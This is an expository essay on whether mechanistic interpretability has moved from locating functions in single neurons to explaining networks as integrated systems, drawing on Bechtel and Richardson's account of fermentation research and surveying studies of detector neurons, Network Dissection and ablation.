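# Has mechanistic interpretability moved from direct localization to integrated systems?

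## Bechtel and Richardson's stages and the parts of a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how neural networks compute their outputs. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, billions of them in the larger language models. Training adjusts those numbers, example by example, until the outputs are good. Nobody writes down the steps by which the trained network recognizes a dog or completes a sentence, so researchers try to recover those steps afterwards. They look for parts inside the network, propose what each part does, and test the proposal by interfering with the part.

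Biologists have long studied cells and brains in much the same way, and philosophers of science have examined how they do this. One influential account is William Bechtel and Robert Richardson's *Discovering Complexity* (1993). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, several strands of thinking about mechanisms began to come together with this book. In many of the book's cases, drawn from physiology, biochemistry, genetics and brain science, research followed a similar course. Scientists first attributed a whole ability to a single part. When that failed, they divided the ability among several parts. In some cases they then found that the parts depended on one another so heavily that a list of parts and their jobs explained rather little, and they had to explain the ability by how the system was organized.

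On the retracing reading, interpretability has gone through the same stages in order, from single neurons with single jobs, through small groups of cooperating parts, to systems explained mostly by the interactions within them. On the new-parts reading, researchers have instead picked different parts and started again each time they failed to match parts with functions. Both readings describe the same events, and they differ most over what to expect next. If the retracing reading is right, claims that one part does one job belong to an early stage that better work will leave behind, but if the new-parts reading is right, a better catalogue of parts might yet make such claims true. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to find the part behind some bad behavior in a model and then monitor it or switch it off.

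### The three stages

In *Cognitive Strategies and Scientific Discovery* and the chapter after it, Bechtel and Richardson (1993) describe two linked strategies. Decomposition is the assumption that one activity of a system results from a small number of subordinate functions that interact little. Localization means identifying those functions with particular components. Bechtel and Richardson call both strategies heuristics, meaning shortcuts that people with limited memory and patience use on problems too large to search completely. Such heuristics fail systematically, because they mislead when the system isn't built as they assume.

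Direct localization is the extreme form, in which researchers hold a single component responsible for a whole range of phenomena. For example, they may claim that the rear lobes of the brain are responsible for vision or that the cell nucleus is responsible for genetic control. Bechtel and Richardson remark that researchers often start from this assumption when they first model a system but seldom keep it. Ylikoski points out in *The heuristic of decomposition and localization* that even a correct direct localization only identifies what produces the effect. Researchers must still explain how the processes inside that part produce it.

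In complex localization, researchers divide the ability into sub-tasks, assign each sub-task to a different component, and assume the components pass their results along in a fairly simple sequence. *Dynamics and Decomposition* (Bechtel, 1997) illustrates the change from direct localization with research on language. In 1861 the surgeon Paul Broca attributed articulate speech to one area in the front of the brain, and many of his readers thought he had found the area responsible for language in general. In 1874 Carl Wernicke distinguished several tasks within language and assigned them to different areas.

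Bechtel and Richardson contrast integrated systems with what they call component systems. The parts of a component system interact, and their arrangement affects what the whole does, but each part's own make-up determines how it behaves, so a researcher can take it out and study it alone. In an integrated system, the organization helps determine what the parts do. For instance, subsystems may correct one another, or a part may work only because a later part sends a signal back to it.

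Bechtel argued in 1997 that an integrated system can still have distinct parts, against psychologists and philosophers who took heavy interconnection as proof that the mind has no separable components. His example was Daniel Felleman and David van Essen's map of the macaque monkey's visual system, which shows 32 brain regions and roughly 300 sets of connections between them, about a third of all those possible. Most of the connections run in both directions. Even so, recordings from single cells suggest that some regions deal mainly with color and others with shape or movement. A scientist can therefore describe what each region does, but only by taking the other regions into account.

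### Near-decomposability

All of this rests on an assumption that Bechtel and Richardson took from Herbert Simon, the economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others over short periods and depends on them only in an aggregate way over long periods. For example, the temperature of a well-insulated room in a heated building depends on the room's own radiator over the next minute. Over a day, it follows the general warmth of the surrounding rooms, regardless of the details of their radiators.

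Assuming that parts interact little turns a problem that people mostly cannot handle into one they can. Bechtel and Richardson illustrate this with an example from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Suppose a biologist wants to describe a population in terms of five genes, each with two variants. If the genes are inherited independently, the biologist needs only five numbers, one for each gene. If they tend to be inherited together, the biologist has to track combinations, which takes 31 numbers. With ten genes, the biologist needs ten numbers in the first case and more than a thousand in the second.

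Near-decomposability also comes in degrees. The philosopher William Wimsatt suggested measuring it by comparing the strength of interactions within subsystems to the strength of those between them. Bechtel and Richardson treat such a measure as an estimate of how wrong a localizing explanation is likely to be. Researchers rely less on the assumption of near-decomposability as they move from direct localization to integrated systems, which the book describes as only "minimally decomposable".

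Simon thought that nature would be full of nearly decomposable systems, and argued for this with a story about two watchmakers who build watches of a thousand parts and are constantly interrupted by customers. One builds stable subassemblies, and at each interruption loses only the one he is working on. The other loses the whole unfinished watch, because nothing holds together until every part is in place. Simon concluded that evolution favors systems built from stable pieces. Bechtel and Richardson accept this account of how complex systems arise, but add a reply from Wimsatt and the biologist Richard Levins that parts adapt to one another once they are combined. The parts specialize, come to depend on each other, and lose the capacity to work alone, so a system may start out decomposable and become less so.

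This reply has some force for artificial networks, which if anything fit Simon's argument even less well. Training adjusts the numbers in all parts of an ordinary network together to reduce one overall measure of error, so the parts adapt to one another from the first step and never exist beforehand as stable pieces. A trained network may still turn out to be nearly decomposable, but Simon's watchmaker parable provides little reason to expect it.

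### Fermentation, from one enzyme to a set of cycles

The book's seventh chapter follows research on fermentation, the process by which yeast turns sugar into alcohol and carbon dioxide, through all three stages. Its section titles, as listed by the bookseller AbeBooks, go from a direct localization of fermentation in an enzyme called zymase, to a complex linear model, to an integrated system. Experiments from the 1830s on, which Louis Pasteur confirmed in 1860, seemed to show that fermentation needed living yeast cells, so for much of the nineteenth century it looked like a poor subject for chemistry.

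In 1897 the German chemist Eduard Buchner showed that fermentation can happen without living yeast cells. His *Alcoholic Fermentation Without Yeast Cells* describes grinding brewer's yeast with quartz sand and a fine mineral powder, then pressing the juice out of the paste. When he mixed the juice with a strong cane sugar solution, it began to give off carbon dioxide within an hour and continued for days. The juice still worked after passing through a filter that holds back all yeast cells. Like living brewer's yeast, it fermented glucose, fructose and maltose but not lactose. Buchner concluded that a dissolved substance, "undoubtedly a protein", caused the fermentation, and he named it zymase.

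That is direct localization in a pure form, since it explains one ability by one substance. The experiment supported less than the name implied. Buchner had shown that fermentation can occur outside the cell, in a juice containing a great deal of dissolved protein. He had not isolated a single protein that caused it, and when he precipitated the juice with alcohol and stirred the dried product into water, the filtered liquid had no effect on cane sugar. He also knew that fermentation would be a lot for one enzyme to do. The enzymes then known carried out simple hydrolysis, and he described the breakdown of sugar into alcohol and carbon dioxide as one of the more complicated reactions.

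By 1905 Buchner and his colleague Jakob Meisenheimer were proposing two enzymes instead of one, the first to turn sugar into lactic acid and the second to turn lactic acid into alcohol and carbon dioxide. They were wrong about lactic acid, but the idea of successive steps with separate enzymes lasted. A year later, Harden and Young (1906) reported in *The alcoholic ferment of yeast-juice* that the juice could not ferment glucose without a further substance, which they called a coferment. It survived heating and was small enough to pass through a membrane, so it could hardly be an ordinary enzyme.

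Meanwhile, chemists were looking for the intermediate compounds that form as sugar turns into alcohol. Breaking down glucose with alkalis had given them three candidates with three carbon atoms each: methylglyoxal, glyceraldehyde and dihydroxyacetone. A real intermediate should appear in fermenting cells, and yeast should consume it at least as fast as it consumes sugar. Pyruvic acid, another three-carbon compound, passed both tests. In 1913 Carl Neuberg proposed a scheme in which sugar first splits into two molecules of methylglyoxal and pyruvic acid forms later. Later chemists dropped the methylglyoxal and kept the pyruvic acid. By this time the explanation had become a complex localization, a series of reactions in which an enzyme carries out each step and the next step uses its product.

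The row of reactions turned out to have loops in it. Bechtel notes in *Biological Mechanisms* that biochemists still draw fermentation as a stream from glucose to alcohol, with other reactions off to the side, but that these side reactions often connect distant steps of the main stream. The clearest example involves NAD+, a small molecule that later chemists identified as part of Harden and Young's coferment. In the middle of the pathway, an enzyme transfers hydrogen from a fragment of the sugar to NAD+, which becomes NADH. The cell has only a small stock of NAD+, so this step would soon stop if nothing turned NADH back into NAD+. The last enzyme in the pathway does this in the same reaction that makes the alcohol. A modern textbook chapter, LibreTexts' *Fates of Pyruvate under Anaerobic Conditions Fermentation*, therefore presents alcohol production as a way of regenerating NAD+ so that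 the breakdown of sugar can continue. Someone who studied the last enzyme by itself in a test tube could learn that it makes alcohol, but would find it hard to see that it also keeps an earlier reaction going.

Another loop involves phosphate. The pathway produces ATP, the molecule in which cells store energy for immediate use, but its first steps consume ATP to attach phosphate to the sugar. In normal yeast, a product of these early steps gives rise to a substance that slows them down. Bechtel describes a mutant yeast that has all the enzymes on the main route from sugar to alcohol but lacks this regulatory connection. It keeps attaching phosphate to sugar for as long as it has ATP, and fails to grow even though it has plenty of glucose.

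In *Building interlevel pathways*, Bechtel (1986) discussed the discoveries of the 1930s, when biochemists worked out the role of phosphates. He argued that the systematic structure they found in the cell coordinates the separate reactions, so an explanation of the physiology has to include it. Without that structure, a chemical account of each reaction would have been enough.

### Operations at the right level

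As chemists found more steps, they also changed their idea of what sort of step to look for. Bechtel (2005), in *Mental Mechanisms*, reviews how researchers described the steps over this history and finds that they twice chose unsuitable terms.

In 1789, Antoine Lavoisier described fermentation in terms of chemical elements, which turned out to be too low a level for describing the changes. In his account, the carbon in one portion of the sugar gains oxygen and becomes carbon dioxide, while the rest of the sugar loses oxygen and becomes alcohol. This accounts for the elements but gives no intermediate steps. It also leaves out the structure of the molecules, and organic chemists learned later in the nineteenth century that many combinations of elements that seem possible don't exist as substances.

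The chemists who looked for the intermediates of fermentation around 1900 made the opposite mistake. They had given up on describing the process in terms of elements, but their only word for its steps was the word for the whole process, so they asked whether methylglyoxal would *ferment* as rapidly as sugar. This explained little, because it described fermentation as a set of smaller fermentations.

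Organic chemistry gave biochemists the concept they needed, the molecular group. A molecular group, such as an amino, carboxyl, hydroxyl or phosphate group, is a small cluster of atoms that a reaction adds to a larger molecule, removes from it or moves along it as a unit. Biochemists could then describe fermentation as a pathway of definite steps, none of which was itself a fermentation. Bechtel thinks the operations inside a mechanism usually differ in kind from what the whole mechanism does, and that experiments alone won't reveal them because researchers also need concepts that pick out the right types of operation.

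This makes it harder to treat the new-parts reading as a simple rival to the retracing reading. If interpretability researchers changed what they counted as parts when localization failed, biochemists had done something similar on the way to the book's standard example of an integrated system. The new vocabulary also helped biochemists see the integration, because the phosphate loop is a loop of phosphate groups, and nobody could have drawn it in terms of fermentations or proportions of carbon and oxygen.

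A change of parts therefore isn't enough to decide between the readings, which depends on what researchers did next. If they only assigned each new part its own function, that would favor the new-parts reading. But the new parts may instead have revealed interactions that became central to the explanation, as happened with fermentation. The comparison with fermentation is also imperfect. Bechtel distinguishes parts, which researchers identify by structure, from operations, which they identify by what gets done. The biochemists mainly revised the operations and kept enzymes as the things that performed them, whereas a change from neurons to some other unit is primarily a change of parts.

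Bechtel and Richardson use the term false localization for cases where a system does have separable components but researchers have named the wrong ones, either because the correct division is a different one at the same level or because they were working at the wrong level. They treat the discovery that a system is barely decomposable as a different and more radical failure. On the new-parts reading, interpretability has made a series of false localizations, whereas the retracing reading is right only if researchers have found that neural networks are barely decomposable.

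### Giving up on parts

Some scientists who saw localizations fail rejected mechanism instead of looking for better localizations. The book's fifth chapter discusses two groups of them. One centers on Pierre Flourens, a French physiologist who removed portions of animals' brains and concluded, against the phrenologists, that the cerebral lobes act as a unit. The other consists of vitalists, who held that the processes of life lie beyond ordinary physics and chemistry. These critics were often right about the faults of the mechanistic proposals they criticized, but they generally had little to put in their place. Bechtel and Richardson titled the chapter's conclusion "Settling for Descriptions". A scientist who refuses to take a system apart can still carefully record what it does, but has trouble going beyond that description.

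The ninth chapter is more troubling for the present question because part of it concerns artificial neural networks. It comes after the chapters on integrated systems, in a fourth part of the book on what Bechtel and Richardson call emergent mechanism. The chapter opens under the heading "Dispensing with Modules" and closes with a section on mechanistic explanation "without Functional Decomposition and Localization". Another section covers parallel distributed processing, the name under which psychologists in the 1980s promoted networks of simple units as models of the mind. On this view, a network is still a mechanism, since its behavior comes from its units and their connections, but nobody can divide that behavior into sub-tasks and assign them to the units. Later philosophers have gone further. Silberstein and Chemero's *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies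 in the biological sciences* argues that neuroscience already contains explanations that use neither decomposition nor localization.

So in 1993 Bechtel and Richardson placed networks beyond the third stage of their path. Read literally, the chapter predicts that searching a neural network for parts with specific functions will yield little. Any success in that search is therefore a problem for the book, even if the order of events fits its stages.

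Bechtel soon allowed for more structure. His 1997 paper describes a model by Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan and Andrew Barto, which had three small networks and a fourth that selected which of the three would produce the output. The model had to report either the identity of a letter or its location. During training it came to use one network for location and another, with an extra layer of units, for identity, though nobody had assigned those jobs in advance. Bechtel also describes networks that lose different abilities when damaged in different places, which he attributes to different parts carrying out different tasks.

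By 2005 Bechtel's complaint about networks had changed again, and he now held that most models of the mind described its operations at the wrong level. Models built on symbols and rules described the mind's inner operations as things whole people do, such as reading and writing sentences, which repeats the error of explaining fermentation by little fermentations. Networks took their units from neurons, and he thought such low-level processes were unlikely to provide the right operations either. He thought the right ones were at some level in between and had yet to be found. Bechtel was writing about networks as models of human thought, while interpretability researchers study networks for their own sake, so his argument does not fully apply to their work. Still, he came close to predicting that anyone who wants to explain a network will need units other than its neurons.

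### A common path with choices along it

Bechtel and Richardson present their sequence of stages as a common pattern rather than a law, so a single exception, in interpretability or elsewhere, would not refute it. In 1997 Bechtel called the sequence "a common path" and qualified each step with "often" or "frequently". In their opening chapter, he and Richardson describe decomposition and localization as one strategy among many, suited to problems where researchers do not yet know what a solution would look like. They propose to use it as a kind of null hypothesis about how research will go, so that the effects of other influences, social or technical, are easier to see.

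The publisher's summary of Bechtel and Richardson's *Discovering Complexity* emphasizes "choice points" at which different decisions lead to different models, and the book sets out these choices in flow charts. When a localization fails, a researcher may divide the task more finely, look for the components at another level, or pay more attention to how the components interact. The eighth chapter adds the option of redefining the phenomenon to be explained. Early students of metabolism thought they were explaining how animals produce heat. After Karl Lohmann discovered ATP in 1929, biochemists came to see metabolism as a way of converting the energy in food into a form that other processes can use, and they stopped treating heat as the phenomenon to explain. Failure can be informative at any of these points. Ylikoski gives this as a reason for starting with a hypothesis that is too simple,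 because it tends to fail in a way that people can learn from, whereas a complicated one can go wrong in so many places that they learn little from its failure.

If the stages are a common pattern with branches, the new-parts reading describes one branch, and a field could follow it several times before reaching an integrated system, or without ever reaching one. Bechtel and Richardson also warn about their own method that anyone who tests a pattern on historical cases can pick the cases that fit. Interpretability has produced so many papers that it would be easy to select a few that resemble the history of fermentation research.

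### What a network is made of

Several things in a modern network could count as its parts. One is the *layer*, a stage of the computation that takes in a list of numbers, transforms it, and passes the result to the next layer. A large language model has dozens of layers or more.

A *neuron* is one unit of a layer, and its output is a single number. In the simplest kind of network it multiplies each number it receives by a *weight*, adds up the results together with a constant, and applies a simple function *f* to the total:

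a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

One common choice of *f* replaces negative totals with zero, so the neuron outputs zero unless its weighted inputs add up to a large enough number. Training adjusts the weights, w₁ to wₙ, and the constant *b*. After training, they normally stay fixed, whatever the input.

*Activations* are the numbers the network computes along the way, such as the *a* in the formula, and they change with every input. The weights are like wiring, and the activations are like the signals in the wires. A layer with a thousand neurons produces a thousand activations, which mathematicians treat as the coordinates of a point in a thousand-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed set of proportions among the neurons, for example a lot of neuron 12, a little of neuron 80 and a negative amount of neuron 305. Many researchers have come to treat directions as parts,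 although no single piece of the network corresponds to a direction.

Most language models are transformers, a design with two further components. A transformer splits text into words and pieces of words, and keeps a running list of numbers, the *residual stream*, for each one. Each block of the model takes the stream as input and adds its output back in. If x is the stream before a block and F(x) is the block's output, the stream afterwards is x + F(x). All later blocks can therefore use what an early block adds, unless some block cancels it.

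An *attention head* moves information from one position in the text to another. At each position, it assigns a weight to that position and every earlier one, with the weights adding up to one, and brings in information from them in proportion to those weights. For instance, a head might move information about the subject of a sentence to the position where the model has to produce the verb. Each layer has many heads working in parallel, usually along with a large set of neurons.

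*Ablation* is the main way to test what any of these parts does. A researcher sets a part's activation to zero or to an average value, runs the network again and compares the outputs. The name comes from nineteenth-century physiology, where it meant cutting out a piece of brain. In a network, ablation is exact and reversible, and a researcher can repeat it on a million inputs.

The method still has a logical weakness. Bechtel and Richardson quote the psychologist Richard Gregory's warning that removing a resistor from a radio may make it hum, but nobody should conclude that the resistor was a hum-suppressor. A deficit shows that the system relied on the part somehow. To find out what the part contributes when the system works normally, researchers need other evidence, including some account of how the parts work together. Stimulation, which means turning a part up instead of off, carries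 a similar risk.

All the blocks in a transformer share the residual stream, so the architecture does not separate the parts into groups that interact mainly among themselves. If a transformer is nearly decomposable, in the book's terms, that structure comes from training, and researchers have to find it by measurement.

The other fact is that a transformer has no feedback while it computes its next word, and Bechtel in 1997 treated feedback as the typical sign of an integrated system. Information runs only from earlier layers to later ones. It returns, as NAD+ does in yeast, only after the model has produced a word and taken it in as input. The 1993 definition is broader. Under it, a system is integrated to the extent that its organization helps determine what the parts do, which can happen without a loop. An attention head whose contribution depends on what earlier heads have put into the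 stream would qualify to some extent. The retracing reading could therefore hold within a single computation only under the 1993 definition.

### Five questions for each case

The same questions apply to a neuron that responds to pictures of dogs as to Buchner's juice.

1. What is the part? It may be a neuron, a head, a direction, a set of weights or something stranger. Bechtel and Richardson do not require it to sit in one place, since a functional unit can be spread across a system. They do require evidence that something in the system is really performing the function.

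2. What function do researchers give it? Zymase got the whole job, and a single enzyme in Neuberg's row got one step. The wording deserves attention too. A "dog detector" inside a network that detects dogs sounds a little like a fermentation inside a fermentation.

3. Is the match one to one? It can fail because one part has several functions or because several parts share one. Sharing is not always fatal. Ylikoski notes that different processes can make use of the same region of the brain, provided that the region performs the same sub-task for each of them.

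4. Does the part's operation depend on other parts? Studying it alone will not settle this, as the last enzyme in fermentation shows. Researchers have to change something else in the system and see whether the part still does what they said it did.

5. What did researchers change when the match failed? They may have divided the task more finely, chosen other parts, brought in the interactions, redefined the behavior they were explaining, or stopped looking for parts. A long run of other parts, each given its own function and then dropped, would count for the new-parts reading. The retracing reading needs cases in which researchers kept their parts and found that they could no longer say what one of them did without describing the others.

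## Single neurons as detectors

Neurons were the obvious first place to look for parts of a network with specific functions, because a network is already divided into neurons and anyone can look up which inputs activate each one most. From 2014 on, researchers reported neurons whose highest activations came mostly from one recognizable kind of thing, such as lamps or beds, and began to call them detectors.

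The word "detector" can cover claims of very different strength. The weakest is that a neuron responds to lamps, meaning its activation is high when the picture contains a lamp and low otherwise. Recording activations can support this claim. A stronger claim is that the network uses the neuron for lamps, so that changing its activation changes what the network does with pictures of lamps. Supporting this claim requires an intervention. The strongest claim is that the neuron alone is responsible for lamps, and the network has no other way of recognizing them. Only this last claim is direct localization, and supporting it requires ruling out the rest of the network.

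Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that a network may contain information it never uses.

### Object detectors in a scene classifier

*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla et al., 2014) compared two convolutional networks of the same design. One learned to sort 1.3 million photographs into 1,000 object categories. The other learned to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries, without labels for the objects in them. A convolutional network applies each neuron, usually called a unit, at many positions across the image, so each unit produces a map of activations instead of one number.

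To see what the scene network relied on, Zhou and colleagues took photographs it classified correctly and repeatedly removed the object or region that mattered least to the classification, stopping before the network got the scene wrong. The bed remained in 87% of the bedrooms and a bookcase in 96% of the bookstores, so the network evidently needed objects to recognize scenes.

They then paid workers on the website Amazon Mechanical Turk to label the units. For each unit, a worker saw the 60 image regions that activated it most, named their common theme, and marked any that did not fit. In each layer, about 60% of the units had a theme that fitted more than three quarters of their regions. Themes were more often objects in the later layers, and the network trained on scenes had more units that detected objects than the network trained on objects.

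This is good evidence of what the units respond to most strongly. A unit could also respond a little less strongly to many other things, and its top 60 images would not show that.

### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou et al., 2017) replaced the workers with a fixed procedure whose scores can be compared across networks. The researchers merged several image collections into a dataset called Broden, in which people had already marked more than a thousand concepts, including objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colors. The procedure then treats each unit as if it were meant to outline one of these concepts.

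1. Record the unit's activation at every position in every image, and find the value that it exceeds only 0.5% of the time.
2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its image and keep the regions that reach this value. Call them the unit's mask, M.
3. For each concept, compare the mask with the regions L that people marked, across all the images labeled for that type of concept. The score is the *intersection over union*, the number of pixels in both divided by the number in either:

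IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

4. Count the unit as a detector for the concept if the score is above 0.04. If several concepts pass, keep the one with the highest score.

Suppose the images contain 10 million pixels, so the mask covers 50,000, and lamps cover 30,000. If the mask and the lamps share 12,000 pixels, their union is 50,000 + 30,000 − 12,000 = 68,000 and the score is 12,000 / 68,000, or about 0.18. If they share only 4,000, the score is 4,000 / 76,000, or about 0.053. The unit still counts as a lamp detector in this second case, although 92% of its mask lies outside the lamps and the mask misses 87% of the lamp area.

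*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticizes the cut-off as surprisingly low and unexplained, and adds that only a small fraction of units pass it even in the network that Bau and colleagues rated most interpretable. The low cut-off is partly justified. In the lamp example, a mask of random pixels would score about 0.002, so 0.053 is far above chance. Because a unit's mask covers only 0.5% of the pixels, no unit can score above 0.1 for a concept that covers 5% of them. Bau and colleagues also found that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. The procedure is therefore better for comparing networks than for establishing that a particular unit represents lamps.

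Human raters accepted 71% of Network Dissection's labels for units that people could interpret in the last convolutional layer of one scene network, compared with 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the method's labels, partly because Broden had few suitable concepts. The method also keeps only the best label for each neuron, which hides cases where a neuron responds to several unrelated things.

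### Turning the axes

Each neuron is one axis of its layer's activation space, and the other directions in that space could well have been just as interpretable. A neuron that responds to lamps would then not be special, since almost any mixture of neurons would respond to something people could name. Earlier research had reported this, and Bau and colleagues took it as their default assumption.

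To test it, they took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene network and rotated the axes at random. Each new unit was then a fixed mixture of all the old ones. With only two neurons, one with activation *a* for lamps and one with activation *b* for beds, a turn of 45 degrees would give

(a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2

One of these mixtures responds to both lamps and beds, while the other rises with lamps and falls with beds. The rotation is reversible, so no information is lost. If the later layers reverse it before their usual computation, the network gives the same answers.

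The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), the longer version of the study, reports a significant drop in both of the networks it tested. It also notes that the images that most activate a mixed direction can look highly consistent even when the direction scores worse over the whole data set. Labels based only on a unit's top images therefore call for caution.

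So neurons in these layers were special, and the choice to treat them as parts was not arbitrary. One likely reason is that the network applies its function *f* to each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes different from all others. But the test compared neurons only with random directions, so a carefully chosen direction might still be easier to interpret than any neuron. The test also did not measure whether the network used the detectors. The rotated network had lost most of its detectors but recognized scenes exactly as well, and Bau and colleagues concluded that interpretability has to be measured separately from performance.

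### A neuron for sentiment and a neuron for Spider-Man

The best-known single neuron in a language model detects sentiment. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) at OpenAI, in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next byte of text, roughly the next character. The network used 4,096 units to store a running summary of the text it had processed. Radford and colleagues then used this summary to judge whether movie reviews were positive or negative, a task the network had not been trained on. A simple cut-off on one unit gave the right answer for 92.30% of the reviews, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together.

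Radford and colleagues took this to suggest that a single number held almost all the information about sentiment that the network had kept. The comparison shows only that the other units add little once this one is known, and they may still carry the same information. The search also used a penalty that favors answers with few units. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), which examines neurons found by this kind of search, warns that when several neurons carry nearly the same signal, the search can return a set that predicts well but is not unique. It recommends checking whether neurons outside the set carry nearly the same signal as the chosen ones, and whether the search picks the same neurons from resampled data.

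Radford and colleagues did have evidence that the network used the unit. When they held it at its positive or negative extreme while the network wrote new reviews, the reviews took on the matching sentiment, though some negative ones contained positive sentences. The experiment did not test how well the network could have handled sentiment without the unit.

Goh and colleagues (2021) studied CLIP, an OpenAI vision system that learned from images paired with text, in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. Their main example, neuron 244 in the next-to-last layer of one version of CLIP, responds to photographs of Spider-Man, comics and drawings of him, and the written word "spider". They contrasted it with a person detector in an older network that responds to faces but not significantly to drawings of faces. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* compared it to a neuron in the human brain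 that responds to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her, and her name.

Neurons labeled with a single concept seem to respond to a cluster of associations more than to that concept alone. The Spider-Man neuron also responds to ordinary spiders. Goh and colleagues found no neuron specifically for Jennifer Aniston, only one for the television show *Friends* that responds to her among other things.

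### Selectivity and damage

If a network recognizes cats by means of a cat neuron, removing that neuron should do more harm than removing one that responds a little to everything. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this on three image classifiers. They first scored how selective each unit was:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

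Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activation for all other classes. A unit that averages 9 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.8. A unit that responds equally to all classes scores 0, and one that responds to only one class scores 1.

Morcos and colleagues then set each unit to zero and measured how much the network's error grew. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the added error was 0.095, close to zero, and removing many highly selective units made almost no difference. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Nearly all of that negative correlation came from the early layers. The later layers, where one would expect to find cat neurons, showed no relationship.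 DeepMind (2018), where the group worked, summed up the result by saying that "cat neurons" were no more important than confusing ones.

Zhou and Bau were among those who replied the same year, in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), which objects to judging a unit by overall accuracy. When the researchers removed a unit selective for beds, the network became much worse at recognizing bed-related scenes, but its overall accuracy hardly dropped. This is expected, because a network with 200 equally common classes could forget one completely and lose only half a percentage point of accuracy. *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) adds that removing selective units can reduce accuracy on their own category and improve it on the others, so the effects partly cancel in the total.

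Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they measured selectivity for the classes a network has to choose between, not for features that help it choose. A lamp unit in a scene classifier detects a feature, because "lamp" isn't one of the classes, so strictly speaking the experiment did not test the kind of detector that Zhou and Bau had described.

Bau and colleagues returned to the question in 2020 and, according to Hu and colleagues, found units that people could interpret and whose manipulation changed the network's behavior. This is compatible with a correlation near zero, because the correlation describes all the units together, and some of them can still matter a great deal. Hu and colleagues conclude that researchers should test in each case whether the single neuron is the right part.

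Later ablation studies gave conflicting results. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, removed highly selective units and found only small deficits, and only in some cases. But *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) mentions a 2019 study in which units selective for linguistic features mattered more than less selective units did. Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos, in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), attribute some of the conflict to the method. Removing a neuron from a trained network can't show whether the network needed to learn selective neurons, so they trained networks with a penalty on selectivity instead. Timing may also matter, since *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) finds that removing class-selective neurons does more damage early in training than later.

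A unit's activity can even mislead researchers about the direction of its effect. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) reports that the most prominently active features in the late layers of a vision transformer had become inhibitory.

### What counts as a face unit

Dipani and Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, used methods from neuroscience to ask whether network units that respond selectively to faces, bodies or scenes behave like the brain areas with the same selectivity. Hu and colleagues, a group that includes Murty, cite the study alongside that of Morcos as evidence that selectivity predicts importance poorly. The study only weakly supports that claim, because it did not measure damage to a network's own performance.

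Dipani and Murty found face-selective units in a wide range of trained networks, but none that met the same strict standard in 20 untrained ones. They then compared the networks' responses to 515 photographs with brain scans of eight people. The responses of different people's face areas had a correlation of 0.98 after correction for noise, and the best network fell 0.32 short of the human level. When the researchers used the networks to predict brain activity, leaving out the face-selective units made the predictions only slightly worse, but using only those units made them much worse.

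They also found that two standard sets of test images picked out very different "face-selective" units in the same networks. The face units also exaggerated the difference between human and animal faces. Even the modest claim that a unit responds to faces therefore depends on which faces researchers show it and what they compare those faces with.

### Removing one neuron and removing many

Removing one neuron may do little even when the network depends on the signal it carries, because other neurons may carry the same signal. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) gives a clear example from a language model with a layer designed to be readable. One unit distinguishes function words, such as "the" and "of", from content words. Removing its output changed the model's predictions by less than a thousandth of a nat, a unit of information. Removing the corresponding direction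 from the whole layer's output, which removed the signal from every neuron that carried it, did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of the same size. The study concludes that the unit's firing is good evidence that a feature the network uses is active, but that it would be wrong to say the unit caused the output.

In large models, the effect of one neuron may be too small to measure. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) measured how removing some of a model's 250,880 neurons affected its predictions of written reasoning. The typical effect of a single neuron was about a quarter of what rounding error alone could produce. When the researchers ranked single neurons by importance on each half of their data, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.059, compared with 0.781 for groups of 100 neurons.

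Results are much firmer for groups of neurons than for single neurons. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) found that 2,672 neurons in a small language model, about 7% of the total, had counterparts in another model. Removing them hurt the model far more than removing the same number of other neurons from the same layers. *The LLM Language Network* reports that removing language-selective units from language models caused drastic language deficits, while removing random units did not. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, found that removing different groups of selective units from vision models damaged different kinds of recognition.

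*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) makes the boldest of these claims. It studies a model whose units are laid out on a sheet, as in the brain. Activating a cluster of face-selective units biased the model toward seeing faces, and suppressing the cluster impaired face recognition. The study concludes that face recognition depends on this cluster and not on selective units elsewhere on the sheet. This comes close to direct localization, though to a region of many neurons rather than a single neuron.

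### Who claimed sole responsibility

Few of the researchers who made single neurons famous claimed that one neuron was solely responsible for anything. Zhou and colleagues called objects a "distributed code for scenes" and found several units for some objects. Bau and colleagues expected representations to be partly nonlocal and noted that a concept often matches a combination of units. Goh and colleagues chiefly reported what the Spider-Man neuron responded to.

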